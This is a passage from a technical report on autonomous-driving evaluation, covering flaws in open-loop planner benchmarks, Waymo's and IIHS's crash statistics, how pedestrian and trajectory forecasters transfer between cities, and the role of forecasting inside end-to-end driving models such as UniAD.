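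Three years later, the weakness of learned planners looks more like a weakness of imitation. *DriveMLP* (2026) describes a small network that scored 54 on the same closed-loop test, with other cars replayed, when it was trained by imitation. When it was trained by trial and error in a closed loop, it scored 90, compared with 93 for PDM-Closed. Giving the network the car's own speed and motion raised its score by 12 points when it was trained by trial and error, but lowered it by one point when it was trained by imitation. A larger network trained by imitation lost six points.

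### Scoring well without looking

Researchers found a related problem in tests of planners that work directly from camera images. For years the usual test was nuScenes, a set of 1,000 driving scenes, where the main score is the distance between the planned path and the human driver's over three seconds. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained a small network without camera images, using only 21 numbers that represented the car's past positions, speed and acceleration, and a command such as "turn left". Its average error was 0.29 metres, against 0.37 for the best camera-based model. The command also contained part of the answer, because by common practice it was set to "turn" whenever the recorded car moved more than two metres sideways in the next three seconds.

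The network's paths hit something in 0.19 per cent of cases and the camera-based model's paths in 0.14 per cent, a difference of two or three samples out of 4,819. Zhai and colleagues call their model an impractical toy.

In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the test without the past positions and also measured how often a planned path hits a kerb. UniAD and VAD are camera-based models.

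| Planner | Average distance from the human's path | Paths that hit a road user or object | Paths that hit a kerb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at the present speed | 0.83 m | 1.1% | 8.6% |
| Own motion and command only | 0.35 m | 0.4% | 2.9% |
| UniAD, cameras without own motion | 1.03 m | 0.8% | 1.9% |
| UniAD, cameras and own motion | 0.46 m | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| VAD, cameras and own motion | 0.37 m | 0.3% | 2.5% |

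The car is going straight in 73.9 per cent of the nuScenes data, so its present motion is usually a good guide to the next three seconds. When the researchers replaced VAD's camera images with blank ones, VAD could no longer detect anything, but its planned paths hardly changed. When they set the car's speed to 100 metres per second, it planned absurd paths. VAD's planning thus depended more on the car's own motion than on its cameras, and the crossing predictors that rely on the recording car's speed have the same flaw. Cameras did help on the kerb measure, where UniAD hit kerbs about half as often as the model without camera input.

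*End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) defends open-loop testing, arguing that its problems come from the choice of scenes and metrics and that the tests are quick to run. Later benchmarks have largely followed this reasoning, but *ActWorld-JEPA* (November 2026) still listed the older nuScenes displacement errors beside newer scores.

### The tests in use now

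*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a compromise between the two kinds of test. The model receives real sensor data once and plans four seconds ahead. A simulator then drives the car along that path while everybody else repeats their recorded movements. According to *FlowR2A* (2026), the benchmark keeps only scenes in which the future cannot simply be extrapolated from the past. The score for each scene is

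score = NC · DAC · (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

NC measures whether the car avoids collisions that would be its fault, DAC whether it stays on the road, EP how much progress it makes, TTC whether it keeps enough time to collision, and C how comfortable the ride is. Each lies between 0 and 1. The first two multiply the rest, so a plan that leaves the road scores zero however smooth it is.

Human drivers average 94.8 out of 100 on the first version of NAVSIM, according to *TerraTransfer++* (2026). Almost all their lost points come from progress, where they score 87.5. The model in *Driving on Registers* (2026) reached 94.6 in January 2026, so the test can hardly distinguish the best models from people any more. It also doesn't test whether a model can recover from its own mistakes, because the model plans only once. *BLUE* (2026) notes that NAVSIM does not capture errors that compound or interactions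 that develop over time.

The second version, from *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), adds traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping to the score. It also adds a second stage, in which the model must plan again from artificial camera views that show the scene from slightly different positions, as if the car had drifted. Across many planners, the resulting scores correlated strongly with nuPlan's closed-loop scores, while average displacement error showed almost no correlation. Human drivers score 90.3 on the standard test of this version, according to *SimWAM* (2026). *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) explains that the standard test leaves out the second stage, which is included only in the harder set, navhard. A high score on the second version is therefore stronger evidence if it comes from navhard.

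Bench2Drive is a closed-loop test in the CARLA simulator, with traffic that reacts to the car. It has 220 routes covering 44 kinds of interaction, according to *SparseDriveV2* (2026). Its driving score combines how much of the route the car completes with penalties for infractions. TransFuser v6, a model published in December 2025, scored 95 out of 100. The scenes are computer graphics with scripted hazards, so a model can do well by learning how the simulator behaves. Newer simulators such as AlpaSim generate realistic camera images from recorded drives and let the car move freely through the recreated scenes, according to the survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026).

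Waymo's end-to-end challenge uses human ratings instead. Raters score three possible paths for each scene from 0 to 10, and a model's path earns points based on how it compares with those three. A sensible path can therefore score well even if the recorded driver did something else. Poutine, the 2025 winner, scored 7.99. The test is still open-loop, because nobody drives the chosen path.

### Simulated road users are forecasts too

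A closed-loop simulation needs other road users who react, so the simulator has to forecast what each one would do and then carry out the forecast. Waymo's simulated-agents challenge tests such forecasts directly. A model receives about a second of movement and then simulates the next eight seconds 32 times, moving every agent itself. The score measures how probable the recorded movements are, given the spread of the simulated ones, using features such as speed, distance to others and collisions. TrajTok won in 2025 with a score of 0.785 out of 1.

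These models work much like MotionLM and learn from the same sort of recordings, so they may make the same errors as a car's forecaster. Suppose the forecaster and the simulated drivers have both learned that drivers always brake for a person in the road. The forecast will then always be right in simulation, and no simulated driver will knock a pedestrian into the car's path, as the driver of a Nissan did in the Cruise crash. Running more simulated miles would not test the assumption.

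The nuPlan benchmark has a simpler version of the problem. Its reactive cars follow IDM, and so does the planner that did surprisingly well there. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the benchmark's paper, warns that this may give IDM an unfair advantage. The advantage seems small in Dauner and colleagues' results, where IDM scored 77 with reactive cars and 76 with replayed ones, while the learned planners' scores changed by −4 to +4 points. Neither kind of traffic is realistic. Replayed cars ignore the automated car and seem very aggressive, while IDM cars stick to the middle of their lanes and are too passive. The human driver's own path scores 94 with replayed cars and 80 with reactive ones, probably in part because the reactive cars no longer do what that driver was responding to.

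These tests are even weaker on pedestrians. In nuPlan only the vehicles react, so a recorded pedestrian keeps walking whatever the car does, and NAVSIM replays everyone's recorded movements. Neither test can therefore show whether a planner can handle a pedestrian at the kerb who crosses if the car slows and waits if it doesn't. The reinforcement-learning pedestrian built by Wang, Ebel and colleagues is one attempt to fill this gap. Developers can also include simulated people who behave badly, and can use a different model for the simulated people than the one in the car so that the two share fewer errors.

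### Waymo's crash record

Public roads are the only closed-loop test in which the other road users are certain to behave realistically. Waymo has the largest record, with 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares its number of crashes with the number it would expect from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) reports that this update to the record appeared in late September.

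| Crashes with a reported injury | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Between vehicles at junctions | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Between vehicles, front to rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| All types | about 1,020 | about 180 | −82% |

The difference between seven and the expected 93 is too large to be luck, even though seven is a small count. A standard 95 per cent interval for seven runs from about 3 to 14, so the reduction is between 84 and 97 per cent if the expected figure is right.

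That expected number depends on choices made by Waymo's researchers. They start from police-reported crashes in the counties where the cars operate, leave out motorways, and give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. They also raise the human injury figures because NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the expected number of pedestrian crashes would fall to about 63, and the reduction would still be 89 per cent. The researchers have published their method in peer-reviewed journals, and the crash counts come from reports that Waymo must file with NHTSA, so outsiders can check the arithmetic.

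The comparison still has gaps that are harder to close. Human crash rates are higher late at night, but the mileage data don't allow an adjustment for time of day. None of the cities has much snow. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. Waymo also counts only crashes in which something touched its car, so its count would leave out a cyclist who falls while swerving around one. Police data on human drivers also leave out vehicles that were not touched.

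Another objection is that the human figures include people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, which Streetsblog USA (2026) calls far too low a bar. Waymo answers that nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive, so it cannot calculate their crash rate. That is a fair point about the data, but it means that the 93 per cent figure does not show how the cars compare with Koopman's careful and competent driver. In a separate study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than all drivers and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent car models. The age of people's cars therefore explains little of the gap, though drivers of newer cars may be drunk or distracted too.

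### An independent check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, published its own comparison of automated cars with human drivers in July 2026. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read companies' crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged by hand which crashes an ordinary person would have reported to the police. Of 736 crashes, 22 per cent qualified. Waymo's cars had 64 of these while driving about 50 million miles without a person at the wheel. According to Smart Cities Dive, their rate was 1.28 per million miles, 68 per cent lower than the human drivers' rate of 4.06.

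The result varied by city. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a crash rate 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles. The overall reduction in crashes with injuries was 81 per cent, almost the same as Waymo's own figure, although the researchers, years and method were different. That agreement is the best reason to trust the company's injury numbers, though the two analyses weren't fully independent because the mileage came from Waymo. IIHS's announcement did not give a separate figure for pedestrians.

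IIHS could not calculate a rate for Cruise, Zoox or any other company, because only Waymo publishes its driverless miles. Teoh and colleagues also warn that reading every report by hand will become impossible as fleets grow.

### Why there are few deaths to count

About 42,500 people died on American roads in 2022, when Americans drove 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles. At this rate, human drivers would cause about 3.6 deaths over the 271 million miles that Waymo has driven. About 7,500 of those who died in 2022 were pedestrians, so about 0.6 of the 3.6 expected deaths would be pedestrian deaths. These figures are rough because the national rate includes motorways and country roads, where Waymo has driven little or nothing.

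With so few deaths expected, the count depends heavily on chance. A fleet as safe as the average driver would be expected to have 3.6 deaths in 271 million miles, but it would have one or none about 13 per cent of the time, so even a single death over that distance wouldn't settle whether a fleet is safer than average. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it kills fewer pedestrians than average, a fleet would have to drive about 1.3 billion miles without killing any. Waymo says it hasn't yet driven enough miles to report deaths separately. It includes them in a category for crashes that cause serious injury or worse, and has had about 3 of these compared with an expected 58.

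### What a fleet's crash rate cannot isolate

A low crash rate reflects the whole service, so it doesn't by itself show that the forecasts are good. Waymo's cars also see in every direction, are never driven drunk, are designed to keep to speed limits and can get help from a remote assistant. Any of these could prevent a crash that a poor forecast would have caused. For example, a car that approaches a crossing slowly can still stop after misjudging what a pedestrian will do.

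The largest reduction in crashes is at junctions, where a driver has to judge what crossing traffic will do, so it could be partly due to good forecasting. But people also run red lights at junctions, and a car that never did so would crash less there even if its forecasts were no better than a human driver's.

Front-to-rear crashes account for about half of the remaining injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40 per cent less often. So the Waymo car was probably in front in most of these crashes. Some may have happened because it braked for a pedestrian who was never going to cross, while others would have happened to anybody waiting at a red light. We can't tell from crash counts how many were of each kind.

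To measure how much prediction contributes to safe driving, engineers would have to change only the forecaster, as Tran and colleagues did in simulation. A company could also replay its crashes and near misses, give the planner the other person's actual movements instead of the forecast, and count how many it would have avoided. Waymo's public files list each crash, its location and the miles driven, but not what the software had forecast.

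## What changes from one city or country to another

The driverless miles in Waymo's crash record all come from American cities. In London or Tokyo, a car would encounter traffic that drives on the left, different laws and people with different habits. Any of these differences can make predictions less accurate than they were in American cities, and so can a change in what the cameras record.

### Different pictures, different rules

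The bounding box is the most important input to most crossing predictors, and its size depends on the camera and the street as well as on the pedestrian. Gesnouin, Pechberti and colleagues, whose test of eleven predictors is described below, found that pedestrians in the PIE and JAAD datasets differ in their height in pixels, their lighting and how much of their bodies is hidden. Narrow streets also bring people closer to the car. In *Euro-PVI* (2021), a dataset from Brussels and Leuven, most pedestrians and cyclists came within about 8 metres of the recording car, which is close to the 8.4 metres a car needs to stop from 20 mph with the emergency braking assumed earlier.

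Traffic laws affect what drivers and pedestrians are likely to do. Most American states let a driver turn right at a red light after stopping, while Britain and Japan generally forbid the equivalent left turn. A prediction model trained in Phoenix may therefore overestimate the chance that a car waiting at a red light in London will turn, which should be close to zero. Arizona law required Elaine Herzberg to yield to vehicles when crossing outside a crosswalk, whereas English law lets people cross almost any road where they like.

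### Red lights in Strasbourg and Nagoya

The clearest evidence of different habits comes from *Cultural influence of social information use in pedestrian road-crossing behaviours* (Pelé, Bellut and colleagues, 2017). The researchers filmed pedestrians at three signalled crossings in Strasbourg and four in Nagoya, all on roads with a 50 km/h limit, and analysed 5,445 instances of people crossing. In Strasbourg 41.9 per cent were against the red light, compared with 2.1 per cent in Nagoya. Among people who reached the kerb while the light was red, 76.3 per cent crossed against it in Strasbourg and 5.7 per cent in Nagoya.

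How much pedestrians copied each other also varied. Those in Strasbourg were twice as likely to follow somebody who crossed on red. In *How young pedestrians do explain their risky road crossing behaviors?*, young people interviewed in Tehran said the behaviour of other pedestrians was a main reason they crossed riskily, though interviews cannot show how often this happened.

Pelé and colleagues attribute the gap between the two cities mainly to culture. One city per country is too few to establish that, since signal timing and policing may differ too, and they recommend repeating the study elsewhere. A forecaster doesn't need the cause, but it does need the right local rate. Suppose that a certain movement at the kerb is three times as common among people who go on to cross on red as among those who wait. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of crossing by three:

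| | Crosses on red, before the cue | After the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Strasbourg | 76% | 91% |
| Nagoya | 6% | 15% |

A car that used Strasbourg's crossing rate in Nagoya would brake for people who were going to wait. Using Nagoya's rate in Strasbourg is more dangerous, because the car would too often expect people to wait when they were going to cross. If the cue means the same in both cities, a model fitted to Strasbourg can be corrected for Nagoya by subtracting about 4 from the score z before the sigmoid function turns it into a probability.

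Driver yielding is harder to compare between countries because it depends heavily on the type of crossing. The study of Leeds, Munich and Athens described earlier included only one zebra crossing, so it cannot separate the effect of national habits from that of road markings. Comparisons of the gaps pedestrians accept have the same problem, because those gaps also depend on speed and road width.

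### Eleven crossing predictors on unfamiliar footage

Gesnouin, Pechberti and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Cross-dataset Generalization of Pedestrian Crossing Predictors*, trained eleven models separately on PIE, JAAD-beh and JAAD-all, and tested each on all three. The models ranged from image networks that use only the last frame to PCPA, the attention model from the 2021 benchmark. They left out the car's speed because JAAD has no exact figures, which also removed the most direct evidence of how the driver of the recording car reacted.

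Every model did much worse when trained on PIE and tested on JAAD, or the other way round, and some did worse than random guesses made in proportion to how common crossings were. Models trained on JAAD-all did work well on JAAD-beh, which is a subset of it, but models trained on JAAD-beh did badly on JAAD-all. Both JAAD sets come from the same streets, so changing which pedestrians the researchers include can be enough to make a model fail. PIE and JAAD also differ in cameras, weather and selection of pedestrians, so we can't tell from these results how much of the drop came from moving between Ukraine and Toronto.

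The team then averaged the outputs of three copies of each model, one trained on each dataset. The table shows the AUC for four of the models. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Model | PIE | JAAD-beh | JAAD-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| SingleRNN, a recurrent network | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| PCPA | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| I3D, a general video network | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| VGG16, last frame only | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.76 |

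Even these scores are inflated, because one of the three copies had been trained on the dataset used for testing. No model was clearly best, and general video networks did about as well as models designed for crossing prediction.

The probabilities became less reliable too. Temperature scaling, the correction described earlier, gave I3D the lowest calibration error of six variants in ordinary tests, averaging 4.2 per cent. With the averaged copies, its error was 8.5 per cent, the second worst. A planner that relied on the corrected probabilities would therefore lose much of the benefit in unfamiliar places, where reliable probabilities matter most. A variant that learns a range of values for each weight in its last layer did better, with an error of 4.2 per cent.

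### Path forecasters away from home

Feng, Bahari and colleagues (2024), in *UniTraj*, converted several vehicle datasets to one format and tested forecasters across them. Their score, brier-minFDE, is the minFDE of six paths at six seconds plus (1 − p)², where p is the probability the model gave the closest path. Lower is better. These are the results for MTR, the forecaster described earlier:

| Trained on | Tested on nuScenes | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Tested on Waymo |
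|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 2.86 | 4.50 | 7.38 |
| Argoverse 2 | 3.72 | 2.08 | 4.68 |
| Waymo | 3.10 | 3.63 | 2.13 |
| All three | 2.27 | 1.99 | 2.13 |

Argoverse 2 and Waymo's dataset both come from American cities, yet the model trained on Waymo's data had a 75 per cent higher error on Argoverse 2 than the model trained on Argoverse 2 itself. Some of the gap may come from differences in how the companies label objects and draw maps. To reduce this effect, the team trained a smaller model, AutoBot, on 10,000 samples from each of three cities in one dataset, nuPlan.

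| Trained in | Tested in Pittsburgh | Tested in Boston | Tested in Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Boston | 4.1 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Singapore | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

Singapore's model did worst on average, which the team expected because people there drive on the left. But the side of the road explains only part of the result, since Boston's model did worse in Pittsburgh than in Singapore.

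Distance on the map is also a poor guide to which data will transfer. Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*, trained a network to summarise every scene in 24 datasets as 32 numbers, so that each dataset forms a cloud of points. They measured how well one cloud covers another with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a single number with a bell-shaped distribution, the divergence of the test data from the training data is

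D = ln(σ_train/σ_test) + (σ_test² + (μ_test − μ_train)²)/(2σ_train²) − ½

where μ is the mean and σ the spread. If the means are equal, training data with five times the spread of the test data give D = 1.1, while the reverse gives 10.4. Varied data cover uniform data much better than the other way round. In the real comparison, the divergence was 358 when Waymo's data had to cover nuScenes and 36,602 when nuScenes had to cover Waymo's.

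The team then trained a forecaster on each dataset and tested it on the other 23, for 552 pairs in all. The rank correlation between divergence and error was 0.81, compared with 0.62 for a comparison of average speeds. Recordings from German motorways resembled each other, but Chinese motorway data was closer to data from two American motorways than to the German recordings, perhaps because of similar traffic flow. INTERACTION, which drones recorded in the United States, China, Germany and Bulgaria, was close to Waymo's dataset despite the different cameras. Most pedestrian datasets were far from all the other datasets, so progress on transferring vehicle forecasts may not help with predicting pedestrians.

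### Models that remember the streets

A model can also score well on a new test because it was trained in the same places. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) found in *Don't Test Where You Trained* that 89.6 per cent of the test scenes in the first version of NAVSIM lie within 4 metres of a training scene. They divided the data again so that training and test places did not overlap, then compared models trained on the old and new divisions, using 7,941 scenes that neither group had trained on.

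| Planner | Trained on the original division | Trained without the test places |
|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.5 | 81.4 |
| Latent TransFuser | 81.0 | 77.2 |
| DrivoR | 93.2 | 89.7 |
| Own motion only, no sensors | 64.3 | 62.8 |

The difference was largest where a training drive had passed the same spot in the same direction. There DiffusionDrive lost 6.9 points, compared with 0.7 elsewhere. Models that had trained on the area drew roads that were out of the cameras' view. When they had not trained on the area, DiffusionDrive and DrivoR scored zero about twice as often, and many of the lost points came from driving off the road.

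Löwens and colleagues had earlier left Pittsburgh out of the training data and found no drop in DrivoR's score on a test that uses artificial camera views. Poh and colleagues did the same with the other two camera-based planners but tested them on recorded scenes. Those planners lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one elsewhere. Both the models and the tests differed, so it is unclear why the results disagree. A company that maps each city before it starts can fairly rely on remembered streets, but a score that includes them is weak evidence of how well a planner will drive in a new city.

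### What closes the gap

The most direct remedy is more varied training data. In the table above, MTR's error on nuScenes fell by 21 per cent when it trained on all three datasets, and Feng and colleagues found large gains on turns, which are rare in nuScenes. The hardest scenes, where a simple extrapolation of past movement is most wrong, hardly improved (4.25 to 4.20). The combined data included nuScenes, so these results do not measure performance in a city without local recordings. Foreign recordings can still help. According to *DeepUrban* (2026), adding aerial recordings from Munich to nuScenes training reduced errors on nuScenes by up to 44 per cent.

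Engineers can also fine-tune a trained model, which means continuing to train it briefly on local recordings. *STEP* (2025) describes a test in which models trained mostly on American traffic were then trained on German roundabouts, for a twentieth of the usual number of training passes. Fine-tuning can make a model less accurate on the traffic it was first trained on. Westny and colleagues found that this loss tended to be worse the less the two datasets resembled each other, although they tested only 20 pairs. A company that operates in both places would have to keep both sets of data in training or maintain separate versions of the model.

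A car can be adapted to a city's written rules without recordings of local traffic. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method, LLaDA, in which a language model reads the local traffic code and corrects plans that break it. LLaDA suits explicit rules such as a ban on turning at red, but Wang and colleagues argue that it cannot supply the smooth movements that a road's shape requires. A traffic code also would not show that most people in Strasbourg ignore a red light.

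Their own method, NOMAD, needs a lane map of the new city, its speed limits and a rough figure for traffic density. It works in four steps:

1. Train a driving model to imitate human drivers in the first city.
2. Place simulated cars on the new city's map and give each a destination.
3. Let copies of the model drive all the cars, with a reward of 1 for arriving and a penalty of 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road.
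4. Add a penalty for straying from the original model, so that the cars keep driving like people.

Researchers moved a model from Boston to Singapore and tested it on nine-second scenes. Realism measures how closely the simulated movements match those of local drivers.

| Tested in Singapore | Reached the destination | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Boston model, unchanged | 42% | 0.68 |
| Model trained on 3,200 Singapore recordings | 55% | 0.70 |
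| Boston model after NOMAD | 87–94% | 0.76–0.77 |
| Recorded human driving, converted to the model's steps | 88% | 0.81 |

Training on local recordings and then practising in simulation did only a little better than NOMAD. Most of the gain came from cars staying on the road. The share of attempts in which a car left the road fell from 36 to 0.9 per cent, while the share with a collision fell from 3.9 to 0.7 per cent. Practising on Boston's map helped much less in Singapore, so the local map was essential.

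A car trained with NOMAD does not learn who yields in Singapore, because every simulated driver is a copy of the same model. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues acknowledge that local driving culture is hard to learn from a map. The method has only been tried in simulation. Waymo funds the lead researcher.

Habits have to come from watching people, and a car could do this as it drives. The software starts with the old city's rate p₀, treats it as if it came from n₀ people, and updates it after seeing k of n local people cross on red:

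new rate = (n₀·p₀ + k) / (n₀ + n)

Suppose a car arrives in Nagoya with Strasbourg's 76 per cent as p₀ and 20 as n₀. Its estimate falls to 18 per cent after 100 people, 6 of whom cross on red, and to 7 per cent after 1,000 people, 57 of whom cross. A single car passes most people too quickly to see whether they wait, so a fleet would have to pool its observations. Published methods adapt more complicated models than this simple illustration. AdaptiveDriver adjusts a rule-based planner with a learned simulation of local traffic, but Wang, Rahmani and colleagues report only modest generalisation to new cities, and setting up the simulation requires local recordings.

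Until a forecaster has adapted to a new place, the car can slow down when a scene is unfamiliar. One way to detect this is to check whether the scene's summary numbers differ from those of the training data by more than a set threshold. Westny's results show that this difference predicts errors for whole datasets, which is weaker evidence that it would flag a single dangerous scene. The model's own confidence is a poor warning sign because its calibration gets worse in new places. Slowing down doesn't restore the lost accuracy, but it reduces how far ahead the forecast has to be right. With the controlled braking assumed earlier, going from 30 to 20 mph cuts that from 2.3 seconds to 1.6. If the threshold is too strict, the car would slow down everywhere in its first weeks in a new city.

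### Company plans and outside evidence

Waymo planned to start a passenger pilot in London in April 2026 and a commercial service in September (Popa, *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas*, 2026). A driverless service there needs a safety listing for the vehicle, a passenger permit and Transport for London's consent, and none of these was in place in late August. Uber and the British company Wayve started carrying passengers in early September with a person at the wheel (Associated Press, *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets*, 2026). The Chinese company Baidu is also preparing to enter the London market.

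Waymo began trials in seven Tokyo wards in April 2025 with drivers from the taxi company Nihon Kotsu on board. It aims to launch a driverless service in 2027 and eventually run about 100 cars (News On Japan, *Japan Aims to Launch First Fully Driverless Taxis in 2027*). Nihon Kotsu's staff are helping to adapt the system, and the service still needs regulators' approval (RYT9, *Waymo รุกตลาดญี่ปุ่น เตรียมเปิดบริการเรียกรถไร้คนขับในโตเกียวปีหน้า*, 2026). Waymo (2026) also plans to test a fleet of Toyota cars in Japan in 2027 before sending them to Britain and elsewhere. In Germany, it plans to map streets and test with specialist drivers first (AFP, *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany*, 2026). This slow, local preparation suggests that Waymo does not expect its American software to work abroad unchanged.

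Wayve makes the bolder claim about transfer to new cities. In 2025 it published an account of driving in 500 cities. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues accept this as evidence that a large model can drive without local training in cities similar to those it has seen, but they say that places with distinctly different traffic still require local recordings. The account is Wayve's own, and the drives were supervised, so the person at the wheel may have prevented some failures.

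Waymo's American crash record cannot be assumed to hold in London or Tokyo. Neither city had a driverless service by mid-September, so outsiders had no driverless crash rate to check. The best independent evidence on how results vary by place is the IIHS study, which found that Waymo had a large advantage over human drivers in Phoenix, a smaller one in San Francisco and none in Austin, where it had driven few miles. Some of that variation may come from differences between the cities' human drivers. Waymo's cars also repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin, so local rules can cause trouble even within one country.

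## End-to-end driving models and what becomes of intention prediction

According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Wayve and Tesla are building end-to-end models, in which one trained network turns sensor data directly into driving. Researchers use the term for several designs, which differ in whether the software still forecasts what other people will do and whether the planner uses that forecast.

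### Where the forecast goes

| Design | Forecast of other road users | What the forecast does |
|---|---|---|
| Separate modules, as in Uber's 2018 test car | Yes | Tells the planner what others will do |
| Modules trained together | Yes | Feeds the planner, partly as learned numbers |
| Shared network with separate outputs | Yes | Helps to train the shared layers; the planner never reads it |
| Path only | None | |
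| Words first, then a path | Sometimes, in a sentence | Is meant to guide the path |

In the shared network, one large set of layers processes the images, and smaller branches each produce one output, such as boxes around objects, forecasts or the car's path. Training the forecasting branch can help the shared layers detect cues about movement, which may improve the path. But the car would drive the same way if engineers switched that branch off after training.

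A network that outputs only a path can still respond to people. If the car slows near a woman standing at the kerb, the network may have learned that people who stand like that often step out, or only that human drivers slow down at that kind of corner. The path looks the same either way, and there is no other output to show which it learned.

### UniAD: a forecast inside the network

The best-known model with jointly trained modules is UniAD, which Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, built to work from camera images. It converts the images into a map of learned features, seen from above, and then runs five parts in order:

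1. Tracking finds the agents and follows them.
2. Mapping marks lanes, dividers and crossings.
3. Motion forecasting predicts several paths for every agent together, and treats the automated car as one of the agents.
4. Occupancy forecasting predicts which squares of ground will be occupied at each coming moment.
5. The planner outputs the car's path.

The parts pass each other lists of learned numbers, called queries, instead of boxes and labels. A query can carry hints that a box would leave out, and training can use errors in the final path to adjust all the earlier parts.

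UniAD's planner combines the car's own query, which has already exchanged information with the other agents' queries during motion forecasting, with the feature map and a command such as "turn left". It does not take the forecast paths as input, so an engineer who looks at a forecast on a screen sees something closely related, but not identical, to what the planner used.

Occupancy forecasts reach the planner more directly. After the network has drawn a path τ̂, the software searches for a nearby path τ with the lowest cost:

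cost(τ) = λ₁·(distance between τ and τ̂) + λ₂·Σₜ D(τₜ)

D adds a penalty for each occupied square near the car's position at time t. The penalty shrinks with distance r as exp(−r²/2σ²). If σ is one metre, for example, a square two metres away adds about 14 per cent of the penalty of one directly under the car.

Hu and colleagues tested several versions on recordings from nuScenes.

| Version | Average distance from the human's path | Paths that hit something |
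|---|---|---|
| Shared network with separate outputs | 1.15 m | 0.94% |
| Planner only | 1.13 m | 0.77% |
| With tracking, mapping and motion forecasts | 1.01 m | 0.72% |
| With occupancy forecasts as well | 1.00 m | 0.43% |

They conclude that safe planning needs both kinds of forecast. The table supports this better for occupancy than for motion. If the test set is about the size that Zhai and colleagues used (4,819 samples), motion forecasts and the two parts that feed them prevented about three collisions, and occupancy forecasts prevented about 14 more. Li and colleagues also showed that a network given only the car's own motion can do well on this open-loop test.

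### What happens when researchers remove it

*Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) describes a harder test, in which UniAD and VAD, a lighter model with a similar structure, drove in the CARLA simulator with parts of their networks removed. Traffic kept moving while the networks were computing, so a slow network had to drive on old decisions. The driving score runs from 0 to 100.

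| Part removed | UniAD | VAD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | 31.9 |
| Motion forecasts | 28.8 | 19.7 |
| Occupancy forecasts | 35.9 | |
| Both | 17.2 | |

Without motion forecasts, VAD lost more than a third of its score, while UniAD lost only two points, about as much as its score changed between neighbouring computing speeds in the same study. But when UniAD's occupancy forecasts had already been removed, removing its motion forecasts cut its score in half. UniAD could apparently do without either forecast as long as it had the other.

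Removing only the occupancy forecasts made UniAD drive better when the test counted delay, although these forecasts had prevented more collisions on recordings than any other part of the system. UniAD searched for a safer path only when the occupancy forecast showed a possible collision, so the car was slowest to react when something was in front of it. The search took more than 150 milliseconds, and a car at 30 mph travels two metres in that time.

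These scores come from weak driving models; the best model on the same set of routes has scored 95 under the usual rules. The study also describes the removal of parts as pruning, and removing a part from a trained network may hurt its driving more than training without that part from the start.

Other results are mixed. *MAP* (2025) reports that its baseline planned only slightly worse with its modules' outputs switched off, and proposes a design without tracking, motion forecasts or occupancy forecasts. The model in *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation*, which lacks the usual chain of modules, hit something within three seconds in 0.43 per cent of cases, against 0.71 per cent for UniAD. By contrast, *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (2026) reports that without its prediction module a planner had more collisions on recordings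 and succeeded less often in closed-loop tests. *ProDrive* (2026) trains its planner with the help of a model of how the scene will develop around the car's plan, and the car made less progress without that model.

Most of the evidence against forecasting modules in end-to-end models comes from open-loop tests, while closed-loop results favour keeping some forecast. This difference is expected, because people in a recording do not react to the car. The closed-loop evidence is thin, though, and none of it comes from the large models that companies now train.

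### Models that put reasons into words

Newer models build on general language models, as Waymo's EMMA does on Google's Gemini. EMMA takes camera images, a command such as "turn left" and the car's past motion, and outputs the car's future positions (Vanhoucke, *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*). It can also output surrounding objects and the road layout, according to the EMMA paper as quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. EMMA's researchers acknowledged that its poor spatial reasoning and heavy computing requirements were obstacles to using it in real cars.

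Nvidia's model in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) first generates a short explanation, for example that it is slowing because pedestrians are crossing. A second network then generates a six-second path from the images, the car's recent motion and the explanation.

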